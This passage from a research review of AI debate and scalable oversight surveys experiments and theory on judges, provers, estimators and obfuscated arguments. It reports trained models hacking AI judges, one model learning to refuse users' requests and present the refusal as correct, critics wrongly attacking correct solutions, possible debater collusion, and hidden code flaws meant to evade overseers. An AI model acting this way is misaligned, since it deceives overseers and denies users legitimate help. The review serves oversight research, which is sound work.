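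In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested it on the QuALITY reading questions with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Stronger models from OpenAI and Google checked the final, simplest claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the difference between its probabilities and those verdicts, and trained the prover with reinforcement learning.

Neither player improved reliably. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy wavered around 60%. The prover's reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims were barely related to the original claim, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time.

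Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not a result of small scale, because the game rewards good play but ordinary training may not lead a model to discover it. The larger models they tried failed in much the same way, which gives the argument some support. But Guan and Hou also list model size among the study's limitations and say the transcripts suggest a need for more advanced models.

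The second explanation looks at least as likely. A model that cannot split a claim into relevant parts can't benefit from a game that depends on doing so, however good the incentives are. The researchers also updated the prover only once every five rounds, so it received about 20 updates in 100 rounds. These models did not learn the game under these conditions, but that result might not hold for a much stronger model that could already break down an argument.

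### Would a better judge be harder to fool?

In their post, Kenton and colleagues suspect that using a judge that makes fewer mistakes won't be enough to solve this problem. They think models trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something else prevents that.

Zhou tested whether other judges would catch the errors that had fooled Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge that the model had never trained against, accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 77% after it. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more wrong answers after the training.

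Panels of judges are another possible remedy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calls judge hacking an open challenge and cites theoretical work suggesting that diverse juries could reduce it. But when Zhou required judges from three model families to agree before accepting an answer, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after. These judges saw no critiques, so a panel might do better if it could read a debate.

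The judge became much stricter when Zhou made it commit to its own answer before using the one it had to mark. It then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. Training against this stricter judge did not produce the same hacking. But the remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. By Zhou's calculation, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems the model got wrong, because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning. Scalable oversight is meant for the opposite situation, in which the judge, rather than the model, cannot find the answer.

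Letting the judge reason before it scores an answer also changes what happens in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests, such as writing tasks, that have no single correct answer. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges reasoned first and others gave a score immediately. They then trained other small models to get high scores from these judges.

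Every model trained against a judge without reasoning eventually hacked it. Its score from the training judge approached the maximum while its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the hacking but did not prevent it, and the gpt-oss-120b score peaked higher before falling. An experimenter who stopped training early could have wrongly concluded that larger judges prevented hacking.

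When models were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose along with their scores from the training judge. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the highest-scoring model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse users' requests and present the refusal as correct. These refusals earned high scores from both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b, even after the larger judge's instructions were changed to warn about the trick. The same model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

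Ordinary tests of the judges would not have predicted these results. On a fixed set of answers, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed slightly more with gpt-oss-120b than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the model trained with the non-reasoning judge, and very high scores, for the wrong reasons, to the model trained with the reasoning judge.

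This complicates one of Kenton and colleagues' plans for tasks that have no checkable answers. They suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for known correct answers. Liu and colleagues used much the same arrangement, and a model that had never trained against the more powerful judge still fooled it. Their experiment had no critic, so we don't know whether one would have pointed out the deception or whether the judge would have accepted the criticism.

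## Could the gains shrink or reverse with much stronger models?

Developers want debate to work with models far stronger than any in these experiments. Whether it will depends partly on whether the judge improves along with the debaters. If the judge is a person, or an AI that developers have stopped updating, each new debater model widens the gap in ability, and debate could fail. If developers replace the judge as often as the debaters, the gap may stay the same while both become more capable, and debate could keep improving.

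### A widening gap and a constant one

Engels and colleagues tried to calculate how oversight changes in both cases. They gave every model two ratings for each game they studied, one as the overseer and one as the player trying to defeat oversight. In their debate game, the overseer is the judge, and the other player is a single model that plays both debaters. That model's rating goes up when the judge picks the wrong answer. They then plotted each rating against the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

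Their flat-rising-flat curve has a slope in its rising part, which is the number of points a model gains at the game for each point of general ability. Suppose that judge and debaters are both on the rising part, with slopes m_J and m_D. If g is the judge's general ability and Δ is the debaters' lead over it, then:

judge's rating − debaters' rating = c + (m_J − m_D)g − m_D Δ

Here c is a constant that depends on how much the game favours the judge. The judge loses m_D points for each point added to the debaters' lead. If the judge and the debaters each improve by one point, the lead stays the same and the judge gains m_J − m_D points.

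The table applies this to three invented games. In each, the judge starts with a 50-point advantage, which the Elo formula converts into a success rate of 57%.

| Judge's slope | Debaters' slope | Success if only the debaters gain 400 points | Success if both gain 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 46% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 30% | 40% |

In the middle game, a researcher who upgraded judge and debaters together would see success climb from 57% to 73%. A human judge facing the same new debaters would fall to 46%, which is worse than tossing a coin. (The formula has no floor at 50%, but a judge who noticed the problem could ignore the debate and guess.)

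### What the debate game found

For debate, Engels and colleagues used 13 models and 20 questions from each of four collections. The judge's rating rose with general ability on common misconceptions, formal logic and the QuALITY stories, but hardly at all on Wikipedia questions. The debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat on all four. Debate therefore most resembled the first row of the table. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because an agent specialised in oversight might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

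The judge's rising line is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. It measures how often the judge was right after a debate, including on questions it would have answered correctly without one, and a more capable model probably knows more about common misconceptions. The debaters' line is flat, whereas in Khan and colleagues' tournament better debaters made judges more accurate, which would appear on this scoring as a falling line for debaters. With only 20 questions per collection, a modest fall or rise would be hard to see.

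Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a judge could oversee a much stronger model through intermediate ones. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. This keeps each gap small, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose both slopes are 1 in a game where the overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time, a 400-point advantage. Against an opponent with 800 points more general ability, it would win only 9% of the time. If the overseer instead covers that gap in four steps, overseeing a model 200 points stronger, which oversees another 200 points stronger, and so on, each step succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed about 33% of the time (0.76⁴). If the game favours the opponent at equal ability, extra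 steps generally lower the chance of success, because each one adds another likely failure.

Using the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues predict these success rates when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer:

| Game | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberately hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
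| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues cite this result as showing that debate has the highest success rate of the four games at a fixed gap. But a judge who chooses at random is right half the time in debate, whereas random players almost never win the other three games. At that gap, debate's predicted success rate is 1.7 points above chance, and the rate settles near 50% as the gap widens.

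This seems to contradict the encouraging flat line, because if debaters don't improve with ability, a 400-point gap shouldn't make them harder to judge. Most likely, the first judge in the chain was barely better than chance even against debaters of its own strength. If so, the 51.7% mainly reflects a poor starting judge and is weak evidence about what a competent one could do.

### Why the fitted lines may not continue

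Engels and colleagues tested models with Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points. No judge faced a debater 400 points above it, so the predictions extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The predictions also depend on ratings never levelling off, although the curve that Engels and colleagues proposed includes levelling off.

Another reason for caution is that a flat line may be only the lower plateau of that curve. Suppose the debaters' line in the first game of the earlier table stays flat up to 1500 points and then rises with a slope of 0.5. Tests on models below 1500 would not detect the rise, but a debater at 1900 would have gained 200 points in that game, and the same judge's success rate would drop from 57% to 30%.

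Even a trend that rises with model strength may not measure the skill that will matter later. In the hidden-flaw game, the attacking model had to alter a program so that it still passed its tests, failed on one chosen input, and looked innocent to the overseer. Stronger models won more often, but only because more of their programs met the first two requirements. Among programs that met both, those by stronger models were no better at escaping notice. Once nearly every program meets them, the outcome will depend on whether models learn to hide flaws better, which the fitted slope does not measure.

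Engels and colleagues also instructed the deceptive models to deceive rather than training them to do so. They warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge instead of attacking each other. The weaker models argued the sides they were given, so their results can't be used to predict when such cooperation might start.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The gains could reverse if stronger models become skilled at making arguments whose errors are hard to find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, with human judges and rules based on the 2018 proposal. Barnes and Christiano found several ways for a dishonest debater to cheat and changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, cross-examination can prevent a debater from using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning after hearing the reply. But they had no fix for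 what they called obfuscated arguments. According to the summary in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

The problem arises because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a line of reasoning may be short enough for an AI to check but far too long for the debaters to write out in a form that a person could check. The debaters therefore keep splitting the question, as Alice and Bob did when counting primes, until the judge can check what is left. This works only if the honest debater can tell which part is wrong, as Bob always could.

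Now suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and it is in fact the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number has factors without finding them, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that each one contains no factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of the ten assertions is false, but not which one. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right. Alice then divides the range he picked into ten more, and after three rounds the chance that his range contains the factor is one in a thousand. If he picks a wrong range in any round, the judge ends up checking a true statement and Alice wins.

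Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. She only needs to be able to split the question so that the error could be anywhere, and she can do this without knowing more than Bob or being more capable. Upgrading both debaters equally would not help Bob unless the upgrade let him find factors.

A weak debater is unlikely to discover this strategy, because it requires breaking a hard question into relevant, individually believable parts and keeping them consistent for several rounds. Guan and Hou's small Llama models struggled to break questions into parts. The people in Barnes and Christiano's debates could use the strategy in 2020, when no language model could, so an experiment using only the models of that time would not have revealed the problem.

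The gains also depend on the task. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the honest side could usually find a passage in the story that exposed a lie, so it gained more from greater skill than the dishonest side did. But that advantage could disappear if stronger debaters became better at obfuscation. In the earlier example, the debater's rating was 180 points higher when it argued for right answers than for wrong ones, and the judge was right 74% of the time. If obfuscation added 200 points to its rating for wrong answers and nothing to its rating for right ones, the judge would be right 47% of the time.

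How soon this might happen is uncertain. None of the experiments with language models described so far has shown a debater obfuscating in this way, and most gave debaters too little opportunity to do so. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that obfuscation arose naturally among the human debaters, and infers that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists solving this problem as one of the conditions for relying on debate to train superintelligent AI.

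### Asking for odds instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate as a remedy. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the parts of the argument instead of having to find the flaw in it. Alice, the prover, must say whether the probability she disputes is too high or too low, and her reward is proportional to how far off it is.

In the large-number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, but that he doesn't know which. This commits him to saying that the number isn't prime and that each of Alice's ten assertions has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one. Bob's 90% estimate for that range is then only 10 points too low. If she divides the range into ten and they repeat the process, his error falls to about one point, so she has almost nothing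 to gain from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

The theory guarantees that a dishonest prover can't do well on average against the right estimator, which needs computing power comparable to the prover's. It also guarantees that an honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, but only if the argument is stable and she can answer every question that comes up as it is broken down.

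An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. If ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10, so 1% doubt about each claim can add up to 10% doubt about the conclusion. If two thirds of studies found a drug effective, and the conclusion is that most did, ρ is 4 however many studies there are, so 1% doubt about each study can add up to at most 4% doubt about the conclusion. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than those that rest on a long chain of claims that must all be true.

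The estimator's computing power is comparable to the prover's only if arguments have few levels and few parts at each level. The proof's upper limit on the estimator's size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is also small, at 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels, or 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and there are five levels. The estimator therefore has to be very precise, or a dishonest prover could get as much reward by exploiting errors in the estimates. The limit on the estimator's size grows with the square of the precision required. These are worst-case limits, so a trained model might need far less computing power.

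The 2025 version of the theory had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. The corrected definition, described above, uses each part's overall probability of being wrong.

If the assumptions fail, the protocol rejects the argument rather than rewarding the false answer, because it can't distinguish a true claim with an unstable argument from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. But the protocol could reject more right answers as models grow stronger, because a very capable model may reach them through insights that it can't break into parts it can check. The protocol would then become less useful, rather than favoring false answers.

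In theory, a developer could at least notice that loss without knowing the correct answers, because the prover's average reward falls below a known threshold when training has failed. But this guarantee applies to players that have learned to play close to optimally, which Guan and Hou's models never did.

### Mistakes that both sides share

Debate also depends on at least one participant recognizing a mistake. If the proposer and critic both make the same one, neither will point it out, and a judge that shares it won't notice it alone. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much different language models' mistakes overlap, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One of the judges, Gemma 2 27B,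 graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 open models with 135 million to 72 billion parameters.

If stronger models share more of their mistakes, the gains from debate could shrink even as answers improve. Suppose a proposer is wrong on 10% of questions and the critic makes the same mistake in 80% of those cases. The critic can object only in the other 20%, so it can prevent at most 2 wrong answers per 100 questions. If a new generation of models is wrong only 5% of the time but shares 90% of its mistakes, the critic can prevent at most 0.5 per 100. Overall accuracy would be higher, but the maximum benefit from debate would be a quarter of what it was. A larger share of the remaining errors would also go unnoticed by everyone involved.

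These figures are invented. The models in the 2025 study are now old, so its trend may not have continued at the same rate. Developers could also choose critics from a different family, but that may not be enough, since Zhou's model fooled judges from other families too.

When both debaters believe the same wrong answer, assigning one debater to each answer guarantees that one of them will still argue for the right answer. But that debater has to argue against its own belief, and Carro and colleagues found that models are less persuasive when they do so. If the strongest models share a mistake, assigned debate might therefore help the wrong answer win.

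The alternative is to let the debaters change their minds. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI advisers who have given different answers try to identify the point they really disagree on, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge generally accepts an answer they agree on, and otherwise has to choose between the two. If q is the probability that the judge chooses correctly between them, its accuracy is roughly:

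P(both end up right) + q × P(they still disagree)

In ordinary debate the advisers always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is q, the probability of picking the right adviser when they disagree. Suppose that with the new method both advisers are right 60% of the time, both are wrong 15% of the time, and they disagree 25% of the time. A judge who can only guess, with a q of 50%, would be right 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% in debate. A judge with a q of 90% would be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 90% in debate. Which method is better therefore depends on how strong the judge is relative to the advisers.

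Jiang and colleagues build the limit into their theory by assuming that a judge with no ability of its own picks between debaters at random. In their tests on expert-level questions, judges averaged 49.2% with standard debate and 62.1% with the collaborative method. This supports the idea that debate loses its value when the judge is far behind. However, they call the 15% in the example an "agreement trap", and a weak judge has no protection from it. They study only questions on which the advisers start with different answers and at least one is right, which leaves out mistakes that both make from the start. They also assume that the advisers are honestly trying to find the truth, which is what oversight is supposed to check.

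### Does success now count as evidence?

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic, began by saying that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

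Yudkowsky has long worried about methods that seem to carry over to harder problems and more intelligent systems, then fail at the first stage where failure is fatal. On this view, debate's success with present models is weak evidence that it will work with much stronger ones. A method that will fail later can produce the same early results as one that won't, as the flat line followed by a late rise illustrates. More results from models of similar strength would not help us tell the two apart.

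Irving is more hopeful about the problem but doesn't rely on extending present trends either. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues argue in *Sequent*, the founding statement of a research organisation since renamed Resolution, that experimental work at AI companies is unlikely to give confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will go well. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and runs a podcast, Irving also expected a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence, according to Reed, the interviewer. After such a shift, a trend line fitted to earlier results would no longer hold.

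They seem to differ most on whether anything else could justify confidence. Resolution plans to combine theory with small experiments designed to reproduce problems that appear only above human level. This work might show, for example, that one family of methods fails at a particular obstacle while another survives it. Prover-estimator debate is an attempt at this. Its theorem depends on the two players' computing power relative to each other, not on how capable either is in absolute terms, so it would apply to superintelligent debaters as much as to present ones. But it applies only to questions with stable arguments whose parts the prover can answer, and only if human judgement is right about the simplest parts. Nobody has yet shown how many of the questions people would ask a superintelligence meet these conditions.

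## What can experiments on small models show about stronger ones?

Resolution plans to use small experiments to study problems that may appear only in models more capable than people. Others have argued since at least 2021 that testing methods like debate properly requires highly capable models. If they are right, much of the published evidence has little value, because some experimenters were still using judges and debaters with 8 billion parameters or fewer in 2026.

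### Why a null result with weak models says little

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed that researchers practise on models that already had more knowledge of some subject than the people supervising them. GPT-3, for example, was trained on so much text about illness that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it had been trained to imitate those strangers.

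Cotra's proposed test, sandwiching, uses a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than a second, more expert group. Researchers help the less expert group supervise the model, then check whether it performs as well as it would have under the experts. For instance, people who barely know French might try to train a translation model as well as bilingual people could. The test requires a model that has knowledge its supervisors lack, so Cotra recommended models with far more than a billion parameters and warned that 2021 models might still be too weak to take part in debates.

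Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that debate "can only work on large models", that the most serious safety problems may arise only in models near human level, and that researchers need to see how each method changes as models grow. Anthropic builds and sells such models, so the argument also defends its business. It acknowledged that safety research at the frontier could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but thought that staying far behind would slow vital research. Sam Bowman of Anthropic similarly wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology.

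More recent versions of the argument are less absolute. In 2025, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues wrote that researchers can experiment only on existing models, which they called a fundamental limitation, and suggested trying reasoning models as debaters. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues noted that the three pairs that benefited from debate were also the most capable ones they tested. Wells and colleagues, who trained the Qwen debaters, now think AI companies may want the most capable judge available instead of a deliberately weak one, since newer models seem no less trustworthy than older ones. They still see a use for experiments with weaker judges, because people may have to supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves.

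Debate corrects a judge's mistake only if the critic finds the flaw and the judge recognises that the objection is valid. Suppose a critic finds the flaw in 30% of the wrong answers a judge would otherwise accept, and the judge recognises 30% of valid objections. Debate then corrects only 9% of those mistakes, and a few false objections could cancel out the gain. If both rates were 90%, debate would correct 81%.

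A null result is strong evidence against a method only if a good method would probably have done better. Suppose a protocol is equally likely to be sound or useless, and a useless one always fails. If even a sound protocol would fail nine times out of ten with weak models, a failure lowers the chance that the protocol is sound only from 50% to 47%. If a sound protocol would fail one time in five with strong models, a failure lowers that chance to 17%. Similarly, Valentine does not consider the early failures of visible-evidence debates between GPT-4 models strong evidence against debate, because the team tried for only a few weeks and did no training.

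Positive results with weak models can also be misleading. GPT-4's lies in 2023 were so clumsy that judges often recognized them, and more convincing lies would have been a harder test for the judges.

### Why small models may be enough

How well debate works may depend only on how far the debaters are ahead of the judge. If so, an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter model judges an 8-billion-parameter one could provide some evidence about how debate would work with a person judging a superintelligence. Cotra gives a limited argument for extrapolating to stronger models. If the same kind of help works in several subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, there is no particular reason for it to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

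In the formula of Engels and colleagues, the general level of ability cancels out only if the judge and the debaters gain equally from it (m_J = m_D). In their rough estimates for debate, the judge gained more, which suggests that the level of ability matters as well as the gap between judge and debaters.

Which gap between debater and judge an experimenter measures also matters. On the programming problems used by Elasky and colleagues, the larger Qwen debater and the gpt-oss debater each outscored their judge by almost 9 percentage points at solving the problems, yet only the Qwen judge clearly benefited from debate. The gap in telling right answers from wrong ones fits the results better. Anyone using small models to imitate a future gap therefore needs to know which ability will matter.

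The practical argument for small models is stronger, because researchers can afford to repeat their experiments. Wells and colleagues estimated that training their Qwen model for 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, cost about $250. At that price, running four versions of an experiment three times each would cost about $3,000, and a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much. Results vary by chance between training runs, so a single run on a stronger model may be less informative than several on a weaker one. Even at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues did not repeat their training run on correct answers.

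A commenter on Cotra's post argued for using even smaller models, toy ones built to show one phenomenon at a time. Cotra prefers large models because they make researchers deal with messy details and structural problems that are hard to foresee. Both seem useful for studying debate, since a toy model can show that a set of rules rewards lying but not how often a capable model would find a convincing lie.

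### When does a failure carry over?

Wells and colleagues distinguish the starting conditions of debate training from its rules. The starting conditions are the debaters' instructions and initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The rules specify who speaks when, what each player sees, and how the judge's verdict becomes a reward. Wells and colleagues think the rules determine which outcomes training can settle into, while the starting conditions affect which of these it reaches. They are more interested in the rules because long training may erase the effect of the starting conditions. This happened with the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained, which came to attack almost every solution regardless of their instructions.

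The Qwen critic's harsh attacks are a good example of a failure caused by the rules. The critic benefited whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and it spoke last. Neither rule depends on model size, so Wells and colleagues expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks. The more capable Gemini critic also misled its judge until the researchers limited the length of its critiques.

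Wells and colleagues call the distinction a loose framing, and model strength can still matter under it. The initial weights are a starting condition, so a stronger model might reach a different outcome under the same rules. For instance, a critic that can find real flaws may invent fewer false ones.

Checking whether a model was winning helps show whether the rules or the model caused a failure. The Qwen critic persuaded its judge to reject more and more correct solutions. It had learned to win under rules that rewarded the wrong behavior, so a stronger model could presumably learn to do the same. In Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate, the prover's reward stayed mostly negative. Because that model never learned to play, its failure is weak evidence about how a competent one would behave.

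Successes with small models are harder to generalize to stronger ones. A small model may behave well under a set of rules only because it hasn't found a way to cheat. Kenton and colleagues point out that two AIs could easily collude to fool the judge if they were already somewhat misaligned. They expect debate training to avoid this by starting with models that do not collude. An experiment in which small models never collude can't show that stronger models won't.

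### What can stand in for a stronger model?

Hiding a text from the judge creates a lasting gap in knowledge between judge and debaters, but a single quotation may close it. A person supervising a superintelligence may not understand the decisive evidence even when they can see it. Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note that the reading task in QuALITY is not very complex. They chose unfamiliar scientific subjects instead, but kept the questions simple in structure. Their experiment therefore tests whether a judge can recognise the truth about an unfamiliar subject, and provides less evidence about long chains of reasoning.

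Another approach is to handicap a capable judge. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested using people who could do the task but giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts. Experimenters have denied AI judges a calculator or private reasoning. A strong judge with these handicaps still differs from a weak one. A hurried expert may still recognise a good argument, while a model that must answer at once can't check a calculation even if it knows the subject well. Critiques seem to help mainly judges that check them, so debate could fail with such a model for a reason that wouldn't apply to a patient human judge.

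Handicapping the debaters can also distort results. Arcadia Alignment switched off Claude Sonnet 4.6's private reasoning to save money. The critic then had to look for mistakes in front of the judge, and it often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. These false alarms inclined the judge to distrust the real objection. A critic that could think first might have been more convincing, so this experiment may underestimate what a strong critic can do.

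Best-of-N lets researchers put pressure on strong models that they can't train, but it is expensive. Arcadia Alignment's 52,500 texts per problem cost about $500 at batch prices, enough to train Wells and colleagues' Qwen model twice. The 28 problems in the main analysis cost roughly $14,000. Each additional round of debate multiplies the cost. Another round with 20 responses to each of the 50,000 replies would add a million texts to each problem and raise its cost to around $10,000.

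Best-of-N also treats each problem separately, so unlike training, it can't reinforce a trick that fools the judge slightly more often on every problem. Arcadia Alignment regards a positive result with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It may not even be necessary, because training can teach a skill that the untrained model almost never shows.

People can stand in for stronger debaters, and they produced obfuscated arguments before any language model could. But they can't practise for thousands of rounds, and they are no more capable than a human judge. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the human debates collected by Michael and colleagues to judge, in a test they left out of their paper. Valentine reports that GPT-4 was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and agreed with the human judges much more often in debate.

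However, those debaters had been trying to persuade other people. Valentine suspects that people who knew they were addressing a language model would try strange adversarial strategies, which might work so well that persuasive arguments would no longer tend to be the accurate ones. Valentine would not count this heavily against debate, because current models are much easier to fool in such ways than people are. That is reasonable if the future judge is a person, but the weakness matters a great deal if developers use AI judges in training, as Kenton and colleagues expect.

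### When strong models run out of hard questions

Suitable tasks for the strongest models are hard to find, because researchers need to know the right answers to score a judge, and strong models already solve most tasks that have known answers. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were either unreliably labelled or saturated, meaning that models got nearly everything right. Wells and colleagues also struggled to find tasks that were easy to score but left room for improvement, because developers had already worked to raise their models' scores on many easily scored tasks. Arcadia Alignment chose problems that Sonnet 4.6 solved less than 60% of the time, yet on two of its three tasks, debate with a reply brought accuracy close to the maximum.

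A strong proposer makes few mistakes to study. On 500 problems, a proposer that is right 60% of the time gives 200 wrong answers, and one that is right 95% of the time gives 25. If the judge catches half of the wrong answers, the margin of error on that catch rate, at 95% confidence, is about 7 percentage points for the weaker proposer and 20 for the stronger one.

Faulty answer keys also matter more as models grow stronger. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 problems, and the model answers all 20 correctly. If it makes 400 real mistakes on the other problems, about 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, but if it makes only 20, half of the answers marked wrong are right. A perfect judge would then seem to miss half of the wrong answers. Keeping only the problems a strong model "fails" doesn't fix this, because all the faulty ones remain.

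Experts can supply answers for harder questions, as in sandwiching, but only until models surpass them. A more powerful AI judge could then replace the experts, but Liu and colleagues found that models can fool such a judge too. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that a method might do well in experiments only because the experiments use subjects with known answers. Making every experiment harder would not show whether that is the reason.

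### Three kinds of access

Many researchers can run small models and train them repeatedly. They can also use much stronger models by paying a company for access or downloading ones whose weights are public. Very few can train a frontier model, which is necessary to see what it learns when rewarded for winning debates. Paying for its answers shows only how it already argues.

Open weights also let researchers read the probabilities behind a model's verdict. Arcadia Alignment therefore paired paid debaters with open-weight judges. It would have had to ask a closed judge for every verdict many times to get equally fine-grained scores.

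The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best public closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, with a score gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both comparisons cover only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

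A lag of three or four months is short by the standards of debate research. In 2026, Wells and colleagues still used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, as their main judge. The limit on experiments without training is therefore often the cost of running strong models, not access to them. Experiments that involve training are different. Anthropic's 2023 trial with Claude 2, its flagship at the time, comes closest to debate training on a frontier model. Kenton and colleagues had a large company's resources but trained a model from Google's lighter Flash class.

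### Testing every debater with every judge

Most of these experiments varied the debater, the judge, or both together. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* paired one debater with eight AI judges and with human judges. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues paired one judge with five versions of the debater, then fitted a line to how much higher each version scored when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Five points are too few for a reliable slope. In consultancy, changing only who spoke first and the number of turns moved the slope from −7.2 to 6.8, although the slope stayed positive in all four forms of debate.

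A better experiment would pair every debater with every judge. Suppose researchers choose four debaters and four judges of increasing strength, and 600 questions with one right and one wrong answer each. Debaters and judges see the same evidence. Two copies of each debater argue opposite sides of every question, which produces 2,400 debates. Every judge reads each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped the second time, and also answers every question without a debate. This takes 21,600 verdicts, but the debaters write each debate only once.

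The main result for each pairing is the gain:

gain = judge's accuracy with debate − the same judge's accuracy alone

If debate changes whether the judge is right on about 30% of questions, a test with 600 questions measures each gain in accuracy with a margin of error of about 4 points. With 120 questions, the margin would be about 10 points, too wide to detect many of the effects being studied. The questions should be hard enough that even the strongest judge gets no more than about 80% right alone. Stronger judges have fewer mistakes to correct, so researchers should also report each gain as a share of the errors the judge made alone. A rise from 60% to 75% is 15 points and a rise from 90% to 94% is 4 points, but they remove similar shares of the errors (38% and 40%).

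This table gives invented gains, in points, for one judge with each of the four debaters.

| Pattern | Debater 1 (weakest) | Debater 2 | Debater 3 | Debater 4 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Reversal | 3 | 9 | 4 | −6 |

If researchers tested only the two weaker debaters, they would see no benefit in the threshold case and a promising rise in the reversal case. Even with four debaters, they can't distinguish a true threshold from a steep trend, so if results jumped between two debaters, they would need to test more models of intermediate strength. A real threshold should also appear at a similar level of ability in other model families and on other tasks. To confirm a reversal, the loss must be larger than the margin of error, and researchers should check whether the judge is abandoning correct answers.

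The same grid can show whether only the gap matters. In the next table, each debater is one step stronger than its judge.

| Explanation | Judge 1 with debater 2 | Judge 2 with debater 3 | Judge 3 with debater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gap matters | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Debate improves as both get stronger | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| The judge needs a minimum level of skill | 0 | 8 | 8 |

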